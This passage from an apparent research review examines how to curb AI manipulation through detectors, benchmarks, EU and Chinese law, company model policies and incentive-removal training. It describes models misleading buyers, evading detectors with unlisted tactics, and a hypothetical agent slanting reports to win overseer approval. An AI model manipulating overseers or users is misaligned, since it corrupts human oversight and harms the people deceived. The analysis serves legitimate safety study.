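A filter that removed all eight cues would probably have left the model with most of its influence on policy, but this doesn't mean the list missed most of the manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because, like the shifts of opinion in earlier experiments, it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratios compare a conversation with slanted reading rather than balanced information.

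The model also had a covert goal in both AI conditions, so the 8.8 per cent does not describe an ordinary assistant. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. The judge found cues in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to use them, 22.3 per cent when it had only a goal, and 1.9 per cent when it just had to help the participant decide. Adding the goal multiplied the rate by almost twelve even though the instructions did not mention the cues, and a ban on the cues would leave that goal in place.

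Some manipulative cues may make a system less persuasive. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that contained othering or doubt about the environment. If the cues caused these differences, a developer who filtered out only appeals to fear and guilt would make the model more persuasive.

But the correlations are weak grounds for choosing what to ban. Akbulut and colleagues present them as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so some may be due to chance. They also had to revise the results after finding an error in their data filtering. The causation may also be reversed. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would correlate with failure even if it worked slightly better than the alternatives. To measure each cue's effect, researchers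 would have to assign the cues at random, one at a time.

Results from one country may not hold in another. India differed from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, for example, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### How well detectors recognise the tactics

Detectors do well on obvious examples. Professors who study manipulation and persuasion labelled clear cases for Akbulut and colleagues, and the judge model classified 94.8 per cent of them correctly. It found 93.8 per cent of the cues, and 92.8 per cent of its flags were correct.

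The researchers then assembled a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The new version agreed with human labellers on only 57.3 per cent of these, and the humans rejected about three in ten of its flags. In a small comparison, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15) than with lay people (−0.05), on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With agreement this low, the difficult cases may not have a right answer for a detector to learn.

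Even a good detector produces many false alarms if the tactics are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an assistant's replies contains a listed cue, and that a detector catches 94 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of innocent replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would catch 94 of the 100 with cues and wrongly flag 999 others. Reviewers could check the flagged replies, but a company that blocked them all would block more than ten innocent replies for each one that contained a cue.

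The difficulty varies with the tactic. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. Across 14 models, all since superseded, the patterns appeared in 48 per cent of conversations on average. Three language models judged the conversations, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of human annotators on the same kind of agreement scale.

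| Pattern | What counts | Share of conversations | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text that the user wants rephrased | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Seeming to be a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
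| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

Agreement was highest on harmful generation, which has the least to do with manipulation. One prompt in that category asks for an essay praising starvation diets, and it is easy to see whether the model wrote one. Agreement was much lower on sneaking, where someone has to judge whether a small change in wording altered the meaning.

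Some of the categories also cover behaviour that many users would want. In one user-retention prompt, a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot for encouragement and says they could use a friend. A warm reply can count against the model, so a developer could improve the model's score by making its replies cold.

Kran and colleagues suggest training models against the benchmark. This would probably make the six patterns rarer, but the score would then be poor evidence about other kinds of manipulation. The researchers don't claim that their list is complete. They tried nine patterns before settling on six, which they based mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they expect other products to use different ones, such as nagging by phone notification. A model trained against any detector may also replace the forbidden tactics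 with unlisted ones, as the booking assistant did.

### Passing one test and failing another

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found little sign that a model which rarely manipulates people in one setting is generally less inclined to do so. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 13,590 scenarios in six tasks. The models bargained over tokens, argued for false claims in a debate, contributed to a common pool, sold products, rated candidates on a committee and sorted email.

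The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks when their instructions permitted it, then correlated the rankings for each pair of tasks. The average correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative, meaning the order tended to reverse. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, such correlations are very imprecise. Even if the rankings were unrelated, the correlation between any two would typically differ from zero by about 0.45. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate general tendency, though a strong one looks unlikely. Some of the measures are also questionable. In the common-pool task, a model counted as exploiting the others if it contributed little, which is closer to selfishness than to manipulation. The models also dealt only with other AI models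 or scripted buyers, so the experiment didn't test whether they would manipulate people.

The tasks also differed in what made manipulation more common. In sales, it depended mainly on the product, and models misled the buyer more when an honest answer about known defects would have lost the sale. In bargaining, it depended mainly on the penalty for lying. Zaman and colleagues propose that the need to manipulate matters most when a model distorts facts, while instructions and rewards matter most when it misrepresents what it will do. They correctly predicted the pattern in the sixth task before running it, but the difference between the two kinds of manipulation was not statistically significant once they accounted for having only six tasks (p = 0.106).

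The sales result is the most useful one for anyone testing a model against a list, because a test with only good products would have missed most of the problem. The clinic's developers could make the same mistake by checking only the agent's reports on sound migrations, where a plain report wins approval anyway. They would need to include bad plans that the agent has some reason to defend.

### Showing people the tactics

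Developers can point out the tactics to users instead of removing them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also put a tag under each reply that used a tactic. Users could open the reply to see the phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

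People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, on a scale from 0 to 100, a reduction of 78 per cent. People with the interface also thought the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, although their intention to follow its advice fell by less than their opinion of it. Most did not confront the chatbot. Fewer than 5 per cent of their messages questioned its motives, and about 40 per cent showed no resistance.

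This is a large effect, but the tags came from the chatbot itself rather than from a detector. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan stating which tactic and aim it would use, and the interface took the tags from that plan. The researchers had tried having a language model tag replies from the text alone, but abandoned it. Two of them had tagged 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on the agreement scale), and the model's agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore shows what accurate tags could do if someone found a way to produce them.

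It is also unclear how much naming the tactics helped. Participants received the names along with a general warning and descriptions of the chatbot's hidden aims, and a warning alone might have worked nearly as well. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it could not show whether participants had learned to tell good advice from bad or had become suspicious of everything the chatbot said, which would lead them to reject good advice too.

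If the tags do protect users by making them generally suspicious, they have one advantage over a filter. A user who sees tags on three replies may start to doubt the fourth, even if its tactic is on no list. A filter makes her less suspicious, because it removes the clumsy tactics that might have put her on her guard. But suspicion may not last. The participants had one short conversation, whereas an overseer would see such warnings every day, and the people who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code show how quickly users stop paying attention to a routine prompt.

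### Where lists work

Bans can work well against acts that a model can easily recognise. In the email task, each model sorted a person's messages after reading a hint that the company wanted to keep one topic, such as billing complaints, out of sight. Zaman and colleagues scored how much more often the model buried those messages than others, with 0 meaning equal treatment. When the instructions forbade this, five of the six models scored below 0.06, and the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, scored about 0.2. When the instructions permitted it, four of the six scored between 0.25 and 0.72. In the sales task, all six models complied with a ban. In the debate, however, the instructions made almost no difference to how far the jurors' beliefs moved, perhaps because a model defending the false side can mislead people just by arguing well.

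Compliance with a list is also easy to check. If a chatbot tells a customer that everyone else in her position has already signed, two reviewers can agree that it is applying social pressure without agreeing on a theory of manipulation. They can count such replies from each new version of a model and investigate if the number rises. The customer can complain about a specific sentence, which is much harder if the rule only requires the developer to respect her judgement.

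Preventing these tactics is worthwhile even when they don't change anyone's mind. El-Sayed and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide, and someone who resists a guilt trip has still had to put up with it. A list also gives a model clear grounds to refuse a company's instructions to use such tactics on customers. In the finance studies, the share of people who strengthened their preference rose from 42 to 49 per cent when the model was given instructions of that kind. Refusing those instructions would probably have prevented some of the influence, though most of it would have remained.

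## General standards in law and company rules

Lawmakers and companies can adopt an open standard instead of a list of banned tactics. A standard states what they want to prevent and leaves someone to judge each case. For example, a duty to drive carefully is a standard, and it covers someone who drives at 40 kilometres an hour on black ice, which a rule such as a speed limit of 50 doesn't. But drivers can't be sure beforehand what a court will accept as careful. A standard against manipulation can likewise cover methods that lawmakers or companies didn't foresee, but it leaves developers less certain about what they may do.

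### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits certain AI practices. The first two prohibitions, in paragraphs 1(a) and 1(b), concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

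The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these prohibitions. The Commission wants authorities to read them narrowly because the fines are high. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Paragraph (a) applies to companies that supply or use an AI system, but only if the system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts someone's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

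#### Technique

The law names subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques but defines none of them. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influencing people without their awareness, for example through images that flash past too quickly to notice. The Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, meaning that a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.

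The ban doesn't require a human to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training. The ban can therefore cover the video feed that was hard to classify under most philosophical definitions. But it doesn't cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. People could argue at length over whether that exception applies to a chatbot that learned to flatter users because its developer rewarded good ratings.

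*Recital 29* in the Act's preamble also includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so the legal standard is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

#### Distorted behaviour

The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under paragraph (a), this means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority need not prove that this has already happened if it is likely to happen.

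According to the European Commission, a person can make an informed decision only if she understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Authorities normally ask how a manipulative technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they can ask how it would affect that person.

#### Significant harm

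The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can affect someone other than the person manipulated. The Commission decides whether the harm is significant by considering how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it builds up.

This condition permits a lot of manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

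#### Vulnerable people

Paragraph (b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but nobody has to show that it impaired an informed decision, since these people are already less able to make one. The European Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under paragraph (a).

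### Three cases under Article 5

The first of these invented cases is the clinic's slanted migration report. In the second, a shopping assistant makes expensive products look like the only sensible choice, and each of its 5 million customers spends an extra €4 a month. In the third, a lonely man of 45 tries to cancel a companion chatbot, which tells him that he is abandoning the only one who understands him. He recognises the guilt trip but stays, stops seeing his friends and becomes severely depressed.

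| Case | Technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted report | Yes, as misdirection or misleading information | Yes, if a reasonably careful engineer would miss step fourteen | Only if losing the records could seriously hurt someone |
| Shopping assistant | Probably | Yes, if customers would otherwise have spent less | Doubtful |
| Companion chatbot | Yes, although he notices it | Yes, if he would otherwise have left | Yes |

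The report isn't exempt just because it is true. The European Commission draws on consumer law to interpret distortion, and under that law accurate information can still mislead people through its presentation. The engineer also didn't understand the plan's main risk, so her decision was hardly informed.

Whether the report is illegal then depends on how likely the new backups are to work. If the clinic could lose patients' medication records, the patients could easily suffer significant harm. If the backups were almost certain to work, Article 5 would not apply, even though the agent had manipulated the engineer in the same way. This is a serious gap for overseers, because an approval obtained by manipulation is worthless as evidence even if the plan turns out well.

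The shopping assistant takes €240 million a year from its customers, but only €48 from each. The law is not entirely clear about such small harms. The preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission counts cumulative effects and the number of people affected. But the Commission also says that the effects on each individual should always be material and significant. Harm that builds up for one person is therefore more likely to count than small harms to millions of people. A customer already deep in debt might have a case under paragraph (b), and the others might rely on consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

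The companion case is the strongest, because the Commission itself describes an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and that could contribute to suicidal behaviour. But the same appeal to guilt would probably have been legal under Article 5 if it had only led the man to keep paying for a few more months.

### Criticism and enforcement

The Commission's original proposal banned subliminal techniques, which hide the content of a message. Cohen (2023) criticised this focus in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the greater danger is a system that conceals the intention to influence people and finds each individual's weaknesses. She contrasted a visible health warning, whose purpose is obvious, with a tobacco company paying social media influencers to show cigarettes in their posts. Teenagers can see the cigarettes but may not realise that somebody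 is trying to make them smoke.

She also objected to the draft's division of people into vulnerable groups and everyone else, because a system can find a weakness in anyone. In the experiments with simulated users, for example, a model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red, and no legislator would think to list them as a vulnerable group.

Lawmakers have since addressed much of the first objection by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to paragraph (a). Paragraph (b) still protects only listed groups, but the European Commission says that paragraph (a) can cover manipulation that exploits other weaknesses. In one respect the final law is broader than Cohen's definition, which covers only hidden influence and so would exclude the companion's guilt trip.

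*Strengthening the EU AI Act* criticised a later draft, from June 2023, for leaving central terms undefined, including "personality traits", which appeared six times. Psychologists disagree about whether people have five main traits or six, and a system could also exploit many other characteristics, such as how suggestible someone is or how readily they respond to nudges. The paper advises against listing these characteristics because researchers have yet to discover many of them. A general standard that relies on a list to define one of its terms can therefore be incomplete in the same way as the list. The final version of paragraph (b) drops personality traits and keeps a shorter list.

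The paper's other main concern is that the law protects behaviour rather than preferences. A system might change someone's preferences now but affect her behaviour only years later, when nobody would connect the two. The Commission partly addresses this concern by including effects on how people form values and opinions. But paragraph (a) still requires a distorted decision, so a slow change of preferences would be hard to prosecute until it led to such a decision.

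More definitions may not remove the uncertainty. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement is circular because the law uses informed decisions to determine what manipulation is. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the threshold for a violation is high and includes highly subjective elements. It expects one of these, influence on values and opinions, to be difficult to apply.

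Courts could make the standard clearer, but only once cases reach them. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. Companies may have been complying, or authorities may not have been ready to investigate. Either way, developers still had no ruling on how much harm is significant.

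### China's rules for human-like services

China has specific rules for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from using manipulative algorithms, misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. It also prohibited them from designing services to replace people's social lives, control people psychologically or make them addicted.

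The clause on unreasonable decisions did not separately require significant harm, so it could have covered the companion's guilt trip even if the man had lost only a few months' subscription fees. Someone would still have had to decide which decisions were unreasonable. The draft also included duties that an inspector can easily check, such as reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. But it would probably not have applied to the clinic's agent, which manages a database and doesn't offer companionship.

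### What companies require of their models

A company can apply a standard to every conversation, without waiting for a complaint or proof of harm. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and emphasising them selectively, so the rule directly covers one-sided selections of true facts. It is less clear that the rule covers an agent that learned to write slanted reports because overseers rewarded them, since such an agent may have no agenda.

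Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. Under the constitution, using true statements or selective framing to create a false impression counts as deception. It also includes a test that doesn't depend on recognising a particular technique: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

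The clinic's agent would fail this test if it had to add, "I put the deletion at step fourteen so you would be less likely to notice it." But it could disclose this only if it knew why it had written the report that way. The test also misses manipulation that works even when the person knows about it. The man with the companion chatbot already knew it was making him feel guilty, so the chatbot could have disclosed its method without losing any influence over him.

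Google DeepMind uses a capability threshold in addition to rules of conduct. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines when a model's abilities require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Evaluators can measure such changes without knowing what caused them, so they could detect the influence of an unfamiliar method if it worked on their participants. However, the threshold concerns harm on a very large scale, so a model could remain below it and still manipulate the one engineer who approves its plans.

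Companies disagree about whether such a threshold is useful. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its framework for severe harm, choosing to address it through the Model Spec and its usage policies.

### Forbidding bad means or permitting good ones

Most of these standards forbid bad means of influence. A developer can also permit only approved means. Anthropic has done this too, telling Claude to change beliefs only in legitimate ways, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments.

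The difference matters most for methods that nobody has thought of. If the clinic's developers forbid only the nine manipulative methods they know, the agent may use a tenth. They can rule out the tenth by permitting only evidence and sound argument, unless the method itself consists of evidence or sound argument. Similarly, a computer administrator who allows only approved programs also blocks harmful ones that nobody has written yet, while one who blocks only known harmful programs has to keep up with new ones.

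| Standard | How it restricts influence | Treatment of an unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Forbids bad means that cause significant harm | Legal unless every condition is met |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Forbids bad means and some design goals | Forbidden if it counts as manipulation, misleading information or an emotional trap |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Forbids steering towards the assistant's own agenda | Forbidden if it serves such an agenda |
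| Anthropic's wording on legitimate means | Permits only approved means | Forbidden unless it resembles an approved means |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Counts if it changes people enough when tested |

The European Commission comes close to listing approved means when it describes a lawful persuasive system as one that is open about its objectives, provides relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. But the law prohibits only practices that meet all the conditions of a ban, and falling short of this description isn't enough. Under the law, an investigator has to show that an unfamiliar method is harmful, whereas a model that may use only approved means has to justify the method before using it.

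Rejecting by default also excludes harmless influence. A nurse might tell a joke to calm a patient before an injection, but a chatbot strictly limited to evidence and argument could not. Developers can approve other means, such as kindness or humour, but each addition gives a manipulative system another means to exploit. A legislature could hardly impose such a rule on everyone, since it would prohibit most advertising. The rule is much more reasonable for an AI agent reporting to its overseer, because those reports do not need humour.

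#### One-sided use of approved means

The rule is much weaker against manipulation that uses only approved means, because each means can be legitimate on its own even when the choice among them is not. The slanted report consists of true statements, the prosecutor who chose his tests reported every result, and James, in the philosopher Moti Gorin's example, offered arguments he believed were sound.

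Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a migration plan, six in its favour and four against, and the engineer has time to read five. The agent can choose five facts in 252 ways, all of them true. Six of these selections leave out every fact against the plan. An agent choosing at random would do this once in 42 times on average, but a system seeking approval could do it every time without breaking the rule.

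A second reviewer who knew all ten facts might notice the pattern. If facts were chosen at random, three reports would all contain only favourable facts about once in 74,000 times. The pattern wouldn't prove manipulation, because a good report selects the most important facts, and these may all be favourable when the plan is good. To judge the selection, the reviewer would have to compare the omitted facts with the included ones, and she could do this only if the agent had not also chosen which facts she saw.

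A developer could require the agent to include whatever the engineer would most want to know before deciding. This sensible requirement would exclude the slanted report, but it is another open standard, and someone has to know what she would want to know. Rejecting by default was meant to work without anyone having to recognise the bad cases, which is no longer possible once the choice of what to include matters.

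Rejection by default also works only for things a system can do without. The agent can leave out a joke or an appeal to guilt, but every report has an order, a length and a time of arrival, and each of these can influence the reader. In the experiment with simple games, the timing of real rewards was enough to steer people's choices. Developers can't ban order or timing, but they can set both in advance instead of leaving them to the agent. For example, they might require every report to list irreversible steps first and arrive at nine in the morning. The agent would then have fewer ways to slant its reports, though it would still choose the words.

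### Whether language models can apply a standard

If a standard is to govern millions of conversations, an AI system will have to interpret most of those conversations. Some people who work on alignment think language models already understand manipulation well enough. On this view, the people in charge can tell a system that its most important instruction is not to manipulate them, ask it what it thinks manipulation means, and correct its answer until they agree. The system's first understanding only needs to be roughly right, because a system that mostly follows instructions will help improve it.

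The main objection is that this approach relies on instructions to repair faults in how a system follows instructions. For example, a system that gives priority to its earliest instructions may ignore a later instruction to stop doing so. Defenders answer that developers will have time to experiment and can question the system about its reasoning while they are still able to change it. Both sides largely agree that a nearly right system could help correct itself, but they disagree about how close to right it has to be.

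The detection tests described earlier support the optimists only on clear cases. Akbulut and colleagues' judge model did well on obvious examples but often disagreed with human labellers on harder ones, and Williams and colleagues' judge let through much of the booking assistant's steering. Where people also disagree with one another, there is no agreed interpretation of the standard for a model to learn.

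A system can also understand a standard without following it. A model that can explain manipulation well in general may still classify its own influence as help, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did in its written reasoning.

Some failures may occur because the judge lacks information rather than understanding. Nobody could tell from the migration report alone that it was slanted, because the evidence is in the full plan. A separate model that read the plan first could check whether the report mentioned the deletion prominently. This seems a better use of a model's judgement than asking whether a report sounds manipulative. But the detection tests described so far mostly gave the judge only the conversation, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would apply the standard if it also had the omitted facts.

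## Removing the incentive to influence people

A list or a standard restricts manipulation only when a person or a model recognises it. Developers could avoid relying on recognition by training a system so that it gains nothing from changing a person's mind. The clinic's agent would then have no reason to use any of the ten methods, including the one its developers don't know about.

Most of these proposals need a baseline, meaning the opinions or wishes a person would have had without the system's influence. Developers who can specify the baseline don't have to list the tactics a system might use to move someone away from it. But specifying it is hard, and researchers have tried several quite different baselines.

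### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses causal influence diagrams to look for incentives. These diagrams have boxes for a system's decisions, its rewards and other relevant factors, with an arrow from each box to any other it directly affects.

A simple diagram for the clinic has four boxes: the agent's choice of report, the report's usefulness, the engineer's opinion of the agent, and the rating she gives, which is the agent's reward. Arrows run from the choice of report to the report's usefulness and to her opinion, and from both of those to the rating.

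The agent has an incentive to control the engineer's opinion if its expected reward would be different had her opinion responded to a report other than the one it sent. Such an incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the agent's decision, through the thing it would control, to its reward. The clinic's diagram has two such chains, so an agent trained on ratings has one reason to write useful reports and another to influence the engineer's opinion. Removing the arrow from the report to her opinion would leave only the reason to write useful reports.

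### Ignoring the path through a person's opinion

Developers can't stop a report from affecting its reader, but they can calculate the agent's reward as if it had no such effect. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective. The developers choose a default action ā, such as sending a plain report in a standard format, and score any other action a by

score(a) = expected reward from a, with her opinion as it would have been after ā.

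Suppose report A is worth 5 to the clinic and also flatters the engineer, which raises her rating by another 4. Report B is worth 7 and doesn't affect her opinion. Ordinary training compares 9 with 7 and picks A. Training that ignores the path through her opinion compares 5 with 7 and picks B. This doesn't require anyone to recognise the flattery, and the calculation would be the same if A had gained its 4 points by a method nobody had identified.

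The developers have to estimate what the engineer's opinion would have been. They could simulate what would have happened under a trusted system, assume that opinions change by some known rule, or treat her opinion as fixed at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues think simulation is the most principled choice, but the simulation has to be good. Experiments alone can't measure influence along one path, except for effects within a single step. The clinic can observe how the engineer rates a slanted report, but not how she would have rated it if she had held the opinion a plain report would have given her.

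In the smallest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to clear the way. An agent scored as if the person had stayed put gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the second agent still takes the short path. When the researchers made one action in ten random, the agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. The researchers consider this flexibility useful, and it often is. But an agent trained this way might also exploit weaknesses it had not caused. It would have no reason to tire the engineer out, but if she was already tired one evening, it could still choose that time to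 send her a bad plan.

### Harm without an incentive

Another report, C, is worth 8 but needlessly makes the engineer doubt her own competence. She dislikes this and takes 3 points off her rating.

| Report | Worth to the clinic | Effect on the rating through her opinion | Ordinary score | Score ignoring her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | −3 | 5 | 8 |

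Under training that ignores her opinion, the agent picks C. It has no incentive either to harm her or to avoid harming her. In this case ordinary training would have done better at avoiding harm, because it at least counts the 3 points she takes off.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their method to things that are "stable", meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. An engineer who hears about the new database only from the agent has much less protection. The researchers know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

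They also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who by assumption grow more interested in whatever it shows them. With ordinary training, the system gradually made users' tastes more predictable. All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed this change without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Tastes still drifted, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. Real content could have worse side effects, since a recommender that accurately picks the articles someone finds most interesting can radicalise him if those articles happen to be radicalising.

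The method also depends on having the right boxes in the diagram. Suppose nine of the ten manipulative tactics work by changing the engineer's opinion, and the tenth is to send her so many reports that she is exhausted by evening and approves whatever is left. If the developers removed only the incentive to change her opinion, the agent would still gain by exhausting her. Instead of a complete list of tactics, they need a complete list of the things about her that a tactic could change. That list is probably shorter, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues pointed out that an AI system might influence a part of someone's mind that nobody has a concept for.

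In the example, the developers knew what each report was worth independently of the engineer's opinion, but often a person's judgement is the only measure developers have. All of the reward then depends on that judgement, so if they exclude the AI's effects on it, they have nothing left to train on.

Farquhar and colleagues treat an earlier proposal, decoupled approval, as a special case of their method. Decoupled approval gives a system feedback on a different action from the one it took, so that an action can't improve its own score by corrupting the feedback. This could work well against an agent that tampers with the rating form, but it would work less well against a slanted report, because the engineer has to read the report to judge it, and reading it misleads her.

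### Penalising changes in what people want

Developers can reduce a system's incentive to influence people by subtracting a penalty from its reward when it changes them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without such a penalty. The researchers scored the recommendations against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random recommender.

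| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Held at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Held at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Expected under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender looks better if judged only by how well it satisfied people at the time. Its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the preferences people started with, so it was satisfying wishes it had helped to create. The penalty lowered the score on current preferences by about 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. Recommenders that learned from an estimated model of the users, rather than the true one, showed much the same pattern.

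A penalty of 1 for every point of change, in either direction, would also solve the clinic's example. A would score 9 − 4 = 5 and C would score 5 − 3 = 2, so training would pick B with 7. But the penalty would apply to corrections as much as to flattery. Suppose report D is worth 6 and corrects a mistake the engineer had believed for years, and she adds 4 points out of gratitude. D would score 10 − 4 = 6, so training would still pick B. The penalty would discourage a system from teaching people or helping them through a crisis, because both are supposed to change them.

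The random recommender is also a debatable baseline. It has no goal, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it changes people too. There is little reason to think that the tastes people would acquire from random articles are the ones a recommender should respect.

### Whose preferences should count

Before developers penalise a system for changing someone's preferences, they need to decide which preferences to go by. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem using a model in which the way a person evaluates a system's actions can change, partly because of those actions.

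In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him believe the theories, and he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets −100 from one exposure, 0 from two and +100 from three. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores higher by converting him. Bob is truly satisfied once converted, though he would have refused beforehand.

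Using Bob's original preferences prevents this but has other faults. If the system starts serving him only after his conversion, it has to keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later changes his mind. It also still has some reasons to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then discovers that he hates it, but has to go on writing to satisfy a wish he no longer has.

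Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Where it breaks |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Preferences at the start | People can't change their minds, and Derek has to remain a poet |
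| Preferences as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that development, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Preferences at each moment, with any departure from that development forbidden | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Preferences in the next moment only | The system can still use clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One set of preferences that developers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still move people away from it |
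| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last of these is the researchers' own proposal, and the only one of the eight that guarantees no version of the person would have been better off without the system. It permits influence if every version approves, which would presumably allow the system to teach Bob to read a map. It would not allow the system to convert him, or to talk him out of a conspiracy theory he already believed, because the version of Bob who believed it would object.

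Carroll and colleagues conclude that limiting how far ahead a system plans cannot remove every incentive to influence people, whatever the limit. A system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to change someone's views if the reward comes later than that. But some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait, for example, wins a click now and erodes the user's trust afterwards, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

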